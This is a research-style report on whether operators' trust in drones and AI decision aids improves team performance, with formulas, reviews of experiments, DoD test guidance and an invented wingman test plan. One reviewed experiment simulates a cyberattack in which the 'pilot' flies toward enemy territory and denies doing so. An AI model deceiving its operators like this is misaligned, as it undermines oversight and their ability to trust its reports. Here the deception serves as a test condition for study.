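Teams that trust their machine more sometimes perform better, but experiments have not yet shown that trust is the cause. Trust can affect performance only by changing what operators do, usually how much they rely on the machine, and reported trust predicts reliance only weakly. Relying on the machine more improves the result only if the machine is right more often than the operators would have been without it.

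### From trust to results and back

Suppose crews who report more trust in their search drone also find more survivors. At least three explanations predict this correlation. Trust may have led crews to act on the drone's alerts faster. Good results may have produced the trust, since a crew that found everyone in the morning will probably rate the drone highly in the afternoon. Or some crews may have had a better drone, which earned more trust and found more people.

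Trust could also help without making operators accept more of the drone's reports. An operator who checks fewer alerts has more time for the radio, and a crew member who trusts a teammate may admit a mistake sooner.

The National Academies committee notes that many studies of system performance define trust as reliance on the machine or compliance with it. Such studies do not test whether trust leads operators to follow the machine. If they report that "trust" improved results, they show at most that following the machine improved results.

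The relationship between trust and performance may also be nonlinear. Webb and Hunt argue that trust only has to be sufficient for the task. If so, and every crew in a test has enough, trust and performance could be uncorrelated even though the crews couldn't have worked without trust.

### Working out a team's accuracy

How much reliance helps depends on four numbers: how often the machine is right (p), how often the operator accepts its right outputs (a), how often the operator accepts its wrong outputs (w), and how often the operator gets the answer right after rejecting an output (h). If the operator's accuracy after rejecting is the same for right and wrong outputs:

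team accuracy = p × a + [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × (1 − w)] × h

The first term counts the right outputs that the operator accepts. The square brackets contain the share of outputs that the operator rejects, and multiplying by h gives the share that the operator then gets right. Wrong outputs that the operator accepts add nothing.

Operators D and E, from the earlier example of reliance counts, both accept 80 percent of the outputs of a machine that is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose that each is right 70 percent of the time after rejecting an output:

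| | Operator D | Operator E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs accepted | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Outputs rejected | 8% + 12% = 20% | 16% + 4% = 20% |
| Rejected, then answered correctly | 20% × 0.7 = 14% | 20% × 0.7 = 14% |
| Team accuracy | 86% | 78% |

D improves on the machine by six points, while E would do better to accept everything. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, for yes-or-no decisions, of how much results can vary at the same acceptance rate. If an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, the team's accuracy can be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent, depending on which outputs they follow.

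In a yes-or-no task, rejecting an answer means choosing the other one, so the operator is always right after rejecting a wrong output and always wrong after rejecting a right one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore add the right outputs accepted to the wrong outputs rejected. D then scores 72 + 12 = 84 percent and E scores 64 + 4 = 68 percent, so poor judgment about when to overrule the machine lowers the score more than under the first formula. The first formula suits a task in which the operator starts again after rejecting an output, for example by sending someone to search the building. Even then, the assumed 70 percent success rate may be too high, because smoke that confuses the drone may confuse a person too. If the operators were right only half the time after rejecting an output, D's team would score 82 percent and E's 74 percent.

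The formula also shows why a general rise in trust may achieve little. If E accepted 90 percent of outputs instead of 80 percent, but got no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, team accuracy would rise from 78 to 79 percent. For an operator like E, each extra ten points of acceptance adds a tenth of the difference between the machine's accuracy and the operator's. If the machine were right only 60 percent of the time, the same increase in trust would lower team accuracy by a point. But if E learned to judge outputs as well as D does, the team would gain eight points without E accepting any more of them.

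### When people and AI systems work together

Experiments on human-AI decisions offer far more data on joint results than studies of drones or robotic vehicles do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. After a correction for small samples, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

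The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment.

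They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, people who followed the AI at random 78 percent of the time and otherwise used their own judgment would also have scored about 69 percent, so there is no sign that participants could tell good advice from bad. If more trust had led them to follow all the advice, scores would have risen four points on the hotel reviews and fallen 17 points on the birds. An intervention that increased trust equally in both tasks could therefore improve performance in one and reduce it in the other.

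Vaccaro and colleagues didn't include trust among the characteristics they compared, so their analysis can't show whether more trusting people did better. It does give reason to doubt that using an AI more will always help. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, which designers often add to help people judge its advice, made no significant difference.

Later research found much the same pattern with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison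 was exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, come closer to the middle of the causal chain, because they examined reliance and accuracy together. They reanalysed over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. The table shows what people did when it contradicted them:

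| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| Effect on accuracy | +7.1 points | −2.6 points |

Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often people choose the machine's answer when it differs from their own. By that definition, reliance in this analysis was only about 29 percent. Switching to the machine's answer improved accuracy by about 4.5 points overall, but people would have gained eight points if they had switched every time they disagreed with it. More willingness to follow the machine would therefore have helped them, even without better judgment. But the analysis included no measure of trust, and people can keep their own answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

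Berger and colleagues also found a way to improve results without changing anyone's trust. In their procedure, a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. When the researchers recombined recorded judgments this way, accuracy was 4.45 points higher than when one person accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

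### Drone crews with a person posing as the machine

The research on human-AI decisions mostly involves one person and one adviser. In a team with several members, trust may also affect how they talk to each other. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) studied this with 22 crews operating a simulated drone. In each crew, one participant planned the route and another photographed targets. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a trained experimenter who communicated by text in a restricted vocabulary.

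The crews flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes each, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. The experimenters sometimes made a display lose its flight data or made the pilot fail to understand a message. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny doing so. Crews overcame about 65 percent of the display faults and 64 percent of the pilot's ordinary failures, but only 41 percent of crews caught the cyberattack.

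McNeese and colleagues observed trust but didn't manipulate it. Participants answered 25 questions after each session. The researchers sorted 20 of the crews into low, medium and high performers, leaving out two that had high scores but overcame few faults. They report that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less. Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two sessions, and this change did not differ significantly between the performance groups.

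The evidence for a link with performance is thin. Averaged over all the questions, the three groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.715). They did differ in their pattern of answers, but only one of the six questions that separated them was about the pilot. It asked whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes even if they couldn't monitor its actions:

| Crews | Average answer |
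| --- | --- |
| Low-performing | 3.31 |
| Medium-performing | 4.35 |
| High-performing | 3.79 |

The medium performers gave the most trusting answer, and the difference between low and high performers wasn't significant. Comparing three groups on 25 questions also produces 75 comparisons, about four of which would be significant by chance.

The other five questions were about the human teammate. The clearest difference in this experiment was that members of weaker crews trusted each other less. That could matter a great deal to a drone crew, but it isn't evidence that the weaker crews would have done better by trusting the drone. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, warns against treating trust in the AI, trust between people and trust in the whole team as interchangeable.

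The timing also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Participants filled out each questionnaire after completing missions, so they already knew how well they had done. The second questionnaire came shortly after the cyberattack, in which the pilot had given them false information. A crew that had just watched its drone head for enemy territory had good reason to trust it less. McNeese and colleagues say that low trust may lead to poor performance or poor performance may lead to low trust, and they call for research to determine which. They nevertheless conclude that trust is important to team performance. The journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), repeats that conclusion.

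### Training that changed trust

A later experiment with the same simulator came closer to a causal test. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, randomly assigned 30 crews to three kinds of training, ten to each. An experimenter again played the pilot. One group received calibration training, which warned them that the pilot was still in development, that it made mistakes, and that they had to be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply and a researcher told the crews to resend the message.

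The second group received coordination training. During practice, the pilot set an example by sending information early and asking for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60. The third group, the controls, learned only the basic tasks. All crews then flew five missions. The first had no faults, and each of the other four had two.

| | Calibration training | Coordination training |
| --- | --- | --- |
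| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | Higher than controls (p = 0.002) | No significant difference from controls (p = 0.164) |
| Speed and success in photographing targets | No significant difference from controls (p = 0.173) | Better than controls (p = 0.007) |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No clear improvement | Better than controls (p = 0.024) |

The training that improved performance didn't raise trust, and crews whose training kept their trust high didn't clearly perform better. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned the training at random. It suggests that these crews needed to learn to pass information to each other in time more than they needed to trust the pilot.

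But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of trust. With ten crews per group, an ordinary comparison of crew averages has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The two trained groups also didn't differ significantly in photographing targets (p = 0.160). The advantage of coordination training may be less certain than it looks, because the test appears to have treated more than 900 target scores from only 30 crews as independent.

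Trust also had little chance to affect performance in this task, because only the pilot could fly the drone and the other two had to keep working with it or give up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that trust might have helped more if crews could have chosen another way to finish the task. Whether the calibration training improved calibration is also debatable. The pilot performed worse after the first mission, so the control group's loss of trust may have been reasonable.

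### Army gunnery with robotic vehicles

Real equipment gives operators more ways to avoid a machine they distrust. In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic combat vehicles, which they controlled from inside an armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the live-fire scores of four crews. Three crews scored 685, 684 and 600 out of 700. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to find and hit targets.

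Most crews therefore shot well, but the soldiers had little trust in the vehicles. They rated them on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Operators | Gunners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Able to work autonomously | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training with the new technology, which probably explains how they scored well despite their low trust. Their caution may have been sensible, since the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and limited speed in autonomous mode. The scores can't show whether using more of the automation would have helped, because the same crews didn't shoot both with and without it.

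Brewer and colleagues only observed trust and didn't test whether it was related to the scores. Four crews would have been too few for such a test, because a correlation between four pairs of numbers has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The gunners also rated the vehicles' autonomous driving poorly, although they hadn't used it themselves. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators influenced the gunners.

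### When a better machine raises both trust and results

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a study for the flight simulator maker CAE, Scielzo and Lin (2025) observed trust and performance during simulated air combat. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience used an F-16 simulator to command four drone wingmen. In each mission, they had to find up to five air-defence targets and ignore decoys. The system combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack.

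The researchers varied the system's accuracy, not trust. Its recommendations were all right in one mission and all wrong in another. In a third, the first three were right and the last two wrong, and the fourth reversed this. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on screen during each mission, using the Continuous Online Numerical Score that Hartzler and colleagues had tested earlier. With more weight given to ratings made close to reports of hits and misses, trust averaged 3.82 in the missions where the system was always right or was right at first, and 2.37 in the other two. Participants also identified targets more accurately in the better missions.

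After each mission, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the drones. Their scores correlated with the accuracy of their identifications (0.41) and with following the system's recommendations (0.48). The trust ratings they gave during the mission weren't significantly related to either. Scielzo and Lin nevertheless conclude that both measures of trust were related to performance, and that higher trust led to better results when the recommendations were good.

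A simpler explanation for the 0.41 correlation between trust and accuracy is that accurate recommendations improved both. If the system's quality correlates at 0.64 with both trust and accuracy, they will correlate with each other at 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, even if neither affects the other. Participants had also received reports on their hits and misses before they answered the questionnaire, so success could have raised their trust directly. The correlation also treats the 81 missions as independent observations, although only 28 people flew them.

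It is puzzling that trust ratings made during missions did not correlate with accuracy. The system's quality affected both so strongly that, judging by the reported effect sizes, the correlation should have been about 0.5. The most trusting people may have made more mistakes when the system was wrong, which would have partly cancelled the correlation. The researchers could test this by comparing trust and accuracy within each mission, where everyone received equally good advice.

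In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), people played a cooperative game with different AI teammates, in teams of two or three, then rated trust, fluency, satisfaction and the balance of work. A new kind of AI teammate improved the teams' scores and received generally favourable ratings. But the researchers changed the teammate, not the players' trust in it, so this study's ratings also can't explain why the scores rose.

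Higher trust can also accompany worse performance, at least in theory. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), Kalluri modelled teams entirely in software. Trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the teams completed only 33.4 percent of their tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, at 38.2. These figures follow from the rules Kalluri chose for how trust grows and fades. They suggest that a team can trust an unreliable robot, but they don't show how often real teams do.

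### Do separate dimensions predict results better?

None of these studies shows that one dimension of trust predicts team performance better than an overall score. They could hardly have done so, because most either didn't measure dimensions separately or didn't compare them with results:

- McNeese and colleagues adapted their questions from the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, but they analysed the 25 questions one by one and didn't report separate scores for ability, integrity and benevolence.
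- Johnson and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with "I trusted the pilot", and also gave them eight questions on the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence. Only the single question showed a significant effect of training. Neither measure rose in the group whose performance improved.
- Besides the vehicles, Brewer and colleagues asked about the crews' camera systems, on a scale from 0 to 100. The robotic vehicles' operators gave them 26.1 for competence, 26.9 for dependability, 26.9 for responsibility and 25.9 for trust. With averages this similar, the separate ratings added almost nothing to the overall one.
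- Scielzo and Lin found that the positive items in their questionnaire, on qualities such as reliability and predictability, overlapped so much that they combined them into one score.

The accuracy formula suggests that understanding is the most promising dimension of trust for predicting accuracy. An operator who thinks more highly of a drone's competence will probably accept more of its outputs, both right and wrong. For Operator E, going from 80 to 90 percent acceptance raised accuracy by only one point. An operator who understands the drone may learn when to doubt it, and so accept more right outputs but fewer wrong ones. That change raised accuracy by eight points. The prediction depends on operators actually understanding the drone, which a tester can check with factual questions.

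Testing this prediction would require more teams than any of the experiments on crews used. Suppose that an overall trust score accounts for 10 percent of the variation in team accuracy, and adding a score for understanding raises this to 13 percent. Researchers would need about 230 teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. They should also teach a random half of the operators how the drone works. Otherwise, a link between understanding and accuracy might only mean that more able operators both understand the drone better and make fewer errors.

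### Raising trust without changing the machine

To show that trust improves performance, researchers have to raise trust in a randomly chosen group of operators and keep everything else the same. Improving a drone doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because a better drone improves results regardless of how much operators trust it. Teaching operators when the drone fails has a similar problem, because they could use that knowledge even if their overall trust stayed the same.

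One option is to vary what operators see before they start. Each operator could watch ten genuine recordings of the same drone searching buildings. Half the operators would see the drone succeed in nine recordings, and the other half would see it succeed in five. The failures should have no visible pattern, so that they don't teach anyone when to doubt the drone. The operators would rate their trust immediately afterwards, before they had any results of their own. Once the experiment is over, the researchers should explain how they selected the recordings.

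Each operator would then judge 100 buildings with a drone that is right either 80 or 60 percent of the time, on a task that people get right 70 percent of the time alone. Suppose that the favourable recordings raise acceptance from 60 to 80 percent, without making operators better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The formula predicts these team accuracies:

| | Less favourable recordings | Favourable recordings |
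| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone right 80% of the time | 76% | 78% |
| Drone right 60% of the time | 64% | 62% |

If trust works by increasing reliance, it should improve performance with the good drone and worsen it with the poor one. If it improved performance with both, it would have to work in some other way, perhaps by leaving operators more time for difficult buildings. If the recordings changed trust but not acceptance, the first step in the explanation, that trust increases reliance, would not hold.

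These effects are small. If individual operators' accuracy has a standard deviation of five points, detecting a two-point difference would take about 100 operators in each of the four groups. If the drone were right 95 percent of the time and people 65 percent, about a dozen per group would be enough, because the same change in acceptance would then change accuracy by six points. Researchers should therefore begin with a task on which the machine is much better or much worse than its operators. An experiment on whole crews would need that many crews per group, because members of the same crew affect each other's results.

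Another group could watch the same recordings but have the software decide which outputs to accept. If the favourable recordings improved results only for operators who made that choice themselves, that would be strong evidence that trust affects performance through reliance.

Whether good performance raises trust needs a separate test. Researchers could give crews the same drone, with the same rate of mistakes, but randomly assign them to easy or hard missions. In the easy missions, survivors would be close to the road and crews would have plenty of time to reach them. If crews trusted the drone more after easy missions, good results would have raised their trust without any improvement in the drone. Testers could then not use trust scores collected only at the end of a trial to explain why some crews did better.

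## What a field test with real operators can measure

Researchers have built trust questionnaires mostly using data from students and online workers, who risked at most a small bonus. Soldiers may answer differently, because a weapon that fails could kill them or someone on their own side. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who work for the US Army, argue that testers need questionnaires written for soldiers and for particular weapons. They say the data behind existing questionnaires come mainly from civilians, or from young military personnel with little operational experience.

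Supporters of general scales can argue that a questionnaire written for one machine also needs validating, and few weapons have enough operators for that. Testers also can't compare two machines if each has its own questions. Some general statements suit any machine. "I understand the system's limitations" means much the same to a soldier with an armed drone as to an office worker with a chatbot. TOAST produced the same two factors in a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. This is some evidence that its structure holds for soldiers, but it doesn't show that soldiers' scores predict what they would do in combat.

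### What US defence guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and took effect on 9 December 2024. Testers must evaluate, among other things:

- whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for
- whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to protect the mission
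- whether there is "confidence between the user and the DoD system"
- whether the person and the machine are effective as a team

The requirement about confidence comes closest to trust, but it is the least useful of the four. A tester could meet it by showing that operators are confident in the system, whether or not that confidence is justified, and the Patriot crews of 2003 would have passed easily. The requirement about unexpected behaviour is more useful, because testers would probably have discovered the problem if they had shown those crews a false missile on the screen.

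The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department plans to extend it to cover both once test methods for them have matured.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) includes trust, calibration, automation bias (following a machine too readily) and algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice too readily) among its measures for the human side of a team. It describes measures of the team itself as "still evolving", but suggests looking at how team members see the situation, hand tasks to each other, and divide resources such as attention.

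The guidebook also summarises a 2024 framework on human-systems integration from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which ai.mil lists among the office's testing resources. The framework covers 13 concepts. These five bear most directly on trust:

| Concept | What testers should do |
| --- | --- |
| Mental models | Check how well operators can predict what the system will do |
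| Boundary awareness | Find out what operators know about the system's limitations |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust in different operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| Workload | Measure it in normal conditions and, where safe, in abnormal ones |
| Training quality | Assess it on typical operators, not on engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews |

This is good advice, and following the first two rows would expose operators who only think they understand a machine. But the framework treats trust as calibrated when operators' reliance matches the system's performance. By that standard, a soldier who distrusts a good drone and uses it only under orders has calibrated trust. Testers should record trust and reliance separately, since this soldier may stop using the drone when the orders end.

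The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) distinguishes trust, which is personal and varies with experience, training and personality, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It says testers should establish when the system works, when it doesn't and when that is unknown. Evaluating teaming requires more than questionnaires, and the suggested measures include accuracy, response time and how well the team carries out the commander's intent. The guidebook is advisory and doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, so a program that labels satellite images would fall under the February guidebook instead.

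On risk, the February guidebook draws on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. Under that guidance, testers also start with the setting, since they have to understand what a system is for before they can identify threats to safety or choose measures. This gives some support to writing questions for a particular use, although the guidance concerns risk in general, not trust.

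### The Army's soldier trust programme

In 2023, the Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy before soldiers receive them. For the centre, Mezzacappa and colleagues studied trust in AI-enabled weapons, mainly armed drones and armed four-legged robots. They collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events:

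| Event | Soldiers | What the soldiers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two operations without robots, with the robots expected by 2030 and with those expected by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems, handled them and heard how they fail |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried new equipment in mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
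| Engineering event | 23 | Used linked sensors, weapons and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot (6 soldiers) |

The researchers used each event to improve later ones. For example, they built the virtual environment from the terrain in the table-top exercise and included difficulties and mistakes they had seen in the mock battles. They also spent a month alongside soldiers, from before their training until after the exercises. They attached audio recorders and body cameras to operators and filmed them as they planned missions, fought and reviewed the results. These recordings can capture what software logs do not, such as a squad leader telling the operator to ignore the drone.

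The live-fire event had the most promising design. The researchers put the 18 drone operators into three groups, whose drones performed at different levels, so they could have tested whether trust follows performance. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers could align its weapon and complete a round of practice. Soldiers' reactions to such failures are worth recording, but these failures were unplanned, so there was no matching group with working equipment for comparison.

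#### The "battle buddy" questions

The questions in which soldiers chose between an AI system and a human "battle buddy" also covered carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Some questions used a scale from 1 to 5, some were true or false, and some required a short written answer.

Soldiers can easily picture choosing between a drone and a buddy to guard their flank, but their answers combine their opinions of both. If two soldiers trust the drone equally, the one with an excellent buddy may choose the buddy, while the one with a careless buddy may choose the drone. A tester needs this comparison to predict which soldier would send the drone, but must also ask about the drone alone to learn how much each soldier trusts it.

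Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis on answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event, which had 67 participants in total. They found four factors:

1. whether the machine follows the mission plan and works properly
2. whether it is negligent or dangerous
3. how it compares with a soldier
4. positive questions about trust, which had negative loadings (a loading shows how strongly, and in which direction, a question is linked to a factor)

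The researchers doubt that this version measures trust clearly, partly because of the fourth factor, which they called odd. Questions that asked about two things at once may have contributed to the problem. For example, a soldier whose robot does only one of the two things in "The robot stays hidden and covers my flank" (an invented item) has no good way to answer.

The negative loadings may be less of a problem than they seem, because a factor's direction is arbitrary. If all the loadings are negative, researchers can reverse their signs and get an ordinary trust factor. How this factor relates to the others matters more. If soldiers who consider the robot dangerous also trust it less, the questionnaire may be measuring trust along with the reasons for it. If perceived danger and trust are unrelated, the researchers' doubts are justified.

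The sample could also have caused the odd result. The three events involved different machines, and if one worked much better than another, the soldiers who used it would have given more favorable answers to many unrelated questions. The test also had only 67 participants. Madsen and Gregor tested their questionnaire on 75, and its factors didn't match their theory either.

None of this shows whether soldiers need their own scale. Researchers could test that by giving the same soldiers a general questionnaire and a weapon-specific one, and seeing which better predicts how often they check the machine's outputs. If the general scale correlated with checking at 0.3, the specific one at 0.45, and the two scales with each other at 0.6, researchers would need about 230 soldiers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is twice as many as took part in the whole programme. In the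 meantime, testers could use a short general scale unchanged and add a few questions about the weapon, each about one thing.

### How many operators a test needs

Even showing that trust is related to behaviour takes more soldiers than any of these events had. If the true correlation between reported trust and reliance is r, the number of operators needed is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

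The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a correlation where there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding one that exists. For a correlation of 0.3, which is twice the average in Patton's review, z is 0.3095 and n is 85. The groups in the Army's programme had between 6 and 26 soldiers:

| Soldiers | Smallest correlation that would be significant | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
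| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.81 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% |
| 18 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 26 | 0.39 | 32% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |

Testers learn very little from a small group if they find no significant correlation, and if they do find one, they will probably overstate it. With ten soldiers, only correlations above 0.63 are significant, and 0.63 is more than twice the true value in this example.

The programme could have got round this problem by combining its events. Researchers can calculate the correlation between trust and use within each group, then average the results, giving larger groups more weight. With the programme's seven groups (counting the live-fire drone and robot groups separately), this method would have detected a true correlation of 0.3 about 85 percent of the time. Simply pooling all 114 soldiers would be misleading, because those whose drones broke would report less trust and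 also use the drones less, which would create a correlation even if more trusting soldiers didn't otherwise use them more.

Combining results from several groups only works if every group answers the same questions and the researchers record comparable behaviour. Mezzacappa and colleagues refined their methods from event to event and adapted them to each machine, which made sense while they were developing a questionnaire. But if the Army wants to know whether soldiers' trust predicts what they do, it should settle on a few questions and behaviours and keep them for several years of exercises, even if the questions are imperfect.

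### Asking the same operators again

Testers can also learn more from a few operators by measuring each one several times. At the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of a platoon who used an armed drone answered questionnaires before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the larger company missions. Comparing each soldier's answers over time removes the effect of many lasting differences between people, such as a general liking for gadgets.

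Changes in trust are much easier to detect when the same soldiers answer both times. Suppose trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and each soldier's scores at two times correlate at 0.6. To detect a one-point fall, a tester needs about 11 soldiers who answer both times, or about 48 in total if separate groups answer before and after. The 11 drone users were therefore just enough to detect a one-point change, but not to identify its cause. After three weeks in the field, soldiers may trust a drone less because it failed or because they are tired of carrying it.

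Repeated answers don't turn ten soldiers into eighty, however. If ten soldiers each give eight ratings, and any two ratings by the same soldier correlate at 0.6, then for estimating average trust the 80 ratings are worth:

80 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = about 15 ratings from different people

Testers who treat all 80 trust ratings as independent, when the same soldiers gave repeated ratings, will be far too confident in their results. They can still use the ratings to test whether soldiers check a drone less on days when they trust it more. That would help them predict the effect of a bad day with the drone, but not which soldiers will use it least.

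### What a simulator can and can't replace

Simulators allow more missions than field tests, and testers can make a simulated drone fail as often as they like without losing a real one. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to combine live and simulated testing to explore safely how systems fail. They must first check that the simulation accurately represents the system's performance and surroundings.

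According to the Department of Defense's February guidebook, simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, though they can help make early tests more realistic. A simulated drone fails only in ways its programmers thought of. Its operator is also in no danger, whereas Lee and See define trust in terms of situations in which a person is vulnerable. Operators may therefore let a simulated drone make decisions that they would check in combat.

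A tester can estimate the size of this problem by having a few operators do the same task in the simulator and in the field. If the operators check 40 percent of the drone's reports in the simulator and 80 percent in the field, the simulator overstates their trust. If two versions of the drone differ by about the same amount in both settings, the tester can still use the simulator to compare the versions.

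### A pilot and a drone wingman

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of an FQ-44 drone in flight, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The FQ-44, built by Anduril, is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a type of drone that the US Air Force is developing to fly with crewed fighters. The pilot gave it "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), leaving the detailed flying to the drone. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct these drones from the air.

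A demonstration like this can show that a pilot is able to direct a drone from the cockpit. To learn whether pilots in general trust the drone to the right degree, testers need to include more pilots and cases where the drone is wrong. It is also hard to question pilots while they are flying a fighter.

The following test plan is invented. A drone flies ahead of a fighter and labels other aircraft as friendly or hostile, and the fighter pilot accepts or rejects each label. Twenty-four pilots from ordinary squadrons each fly ten simulator missions in random order, with ten aircraft to identify per mission. The drone provides labels in eight missions, four in clear conditions and four under radar jamming. In the other two, one in each condition, it sends images without labels, which shows how well pilots identify aircraft on their own. Six of the pilots later fly two missions with a real drone.

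#### Before the missions

The pilots complete TOAST and answer five factual questions, such as what the drone does when it loses contact with the fighter. They then estimate what percentage of the drone's labels will be right in clear conditions and under jamming, and what percentage they would get right themselves.

A few questions should be about this job. Pilots could rate the statements "The drone stays where I send it" and "The drone tells me when it is unsure of a label", and say whether they would prefer this drone or a human wingman for the mission. Testers should not show the answers to the pilots' commanders, or some pilots will give the answers they think the squadron wants.

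#### During the missions

Nobody asks the pilots anything while they fly. The software instead records:

- every label, whether it was right, and whether the pilot accepted it
- whether the pilot opened the drone's image first, and how long the decision took
- every order to the drone, and every time the pilot cancelled one or took closer control
- the drone's position, the state of the radio link and the software version

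Testers also record radio communications and, in the simulator, where the pilots look. The software should stay the same throughout the test, because an update would change the system the pilots are judging. The manual requires testers to state in advance whether anyone will retrain the system's AI during the test.

#### After each mission

Pilots answer the three-item short form of the TIAS, estimate the drone's accuracy in the mission they have just flown, and rate their workload. This takes about a minute, and they do it before learning their results so that a good score doesn't raise their trust. After the last mission, they complete TOAST again and explain a few of their decisions while watching a recording. Testers should include some decisions that went well, because pilots who only discuss mistakes may become defensive.

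#### Which faults to introduce

To find problems with a drone other than wrong labels, testers can use system-theoretic process analysis, which involves mapping who controls what and then asking how each command could cause harm. The Department of Defense's September guidebook describes a 2023 case in which experts applied it to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues. For example, it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the machine. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

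The method divides unsafe commands into four types, which can each supply a fault for the wingman test:

| Type of unsafe command | Fault to introduce | What a good pilot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The drone doesn't report an approaching aircraft | Notices it on the fighter's own radar and sends the drone to look |
| Harmful | The drone labels a friendly aircraft as hostile | Rejects the label |
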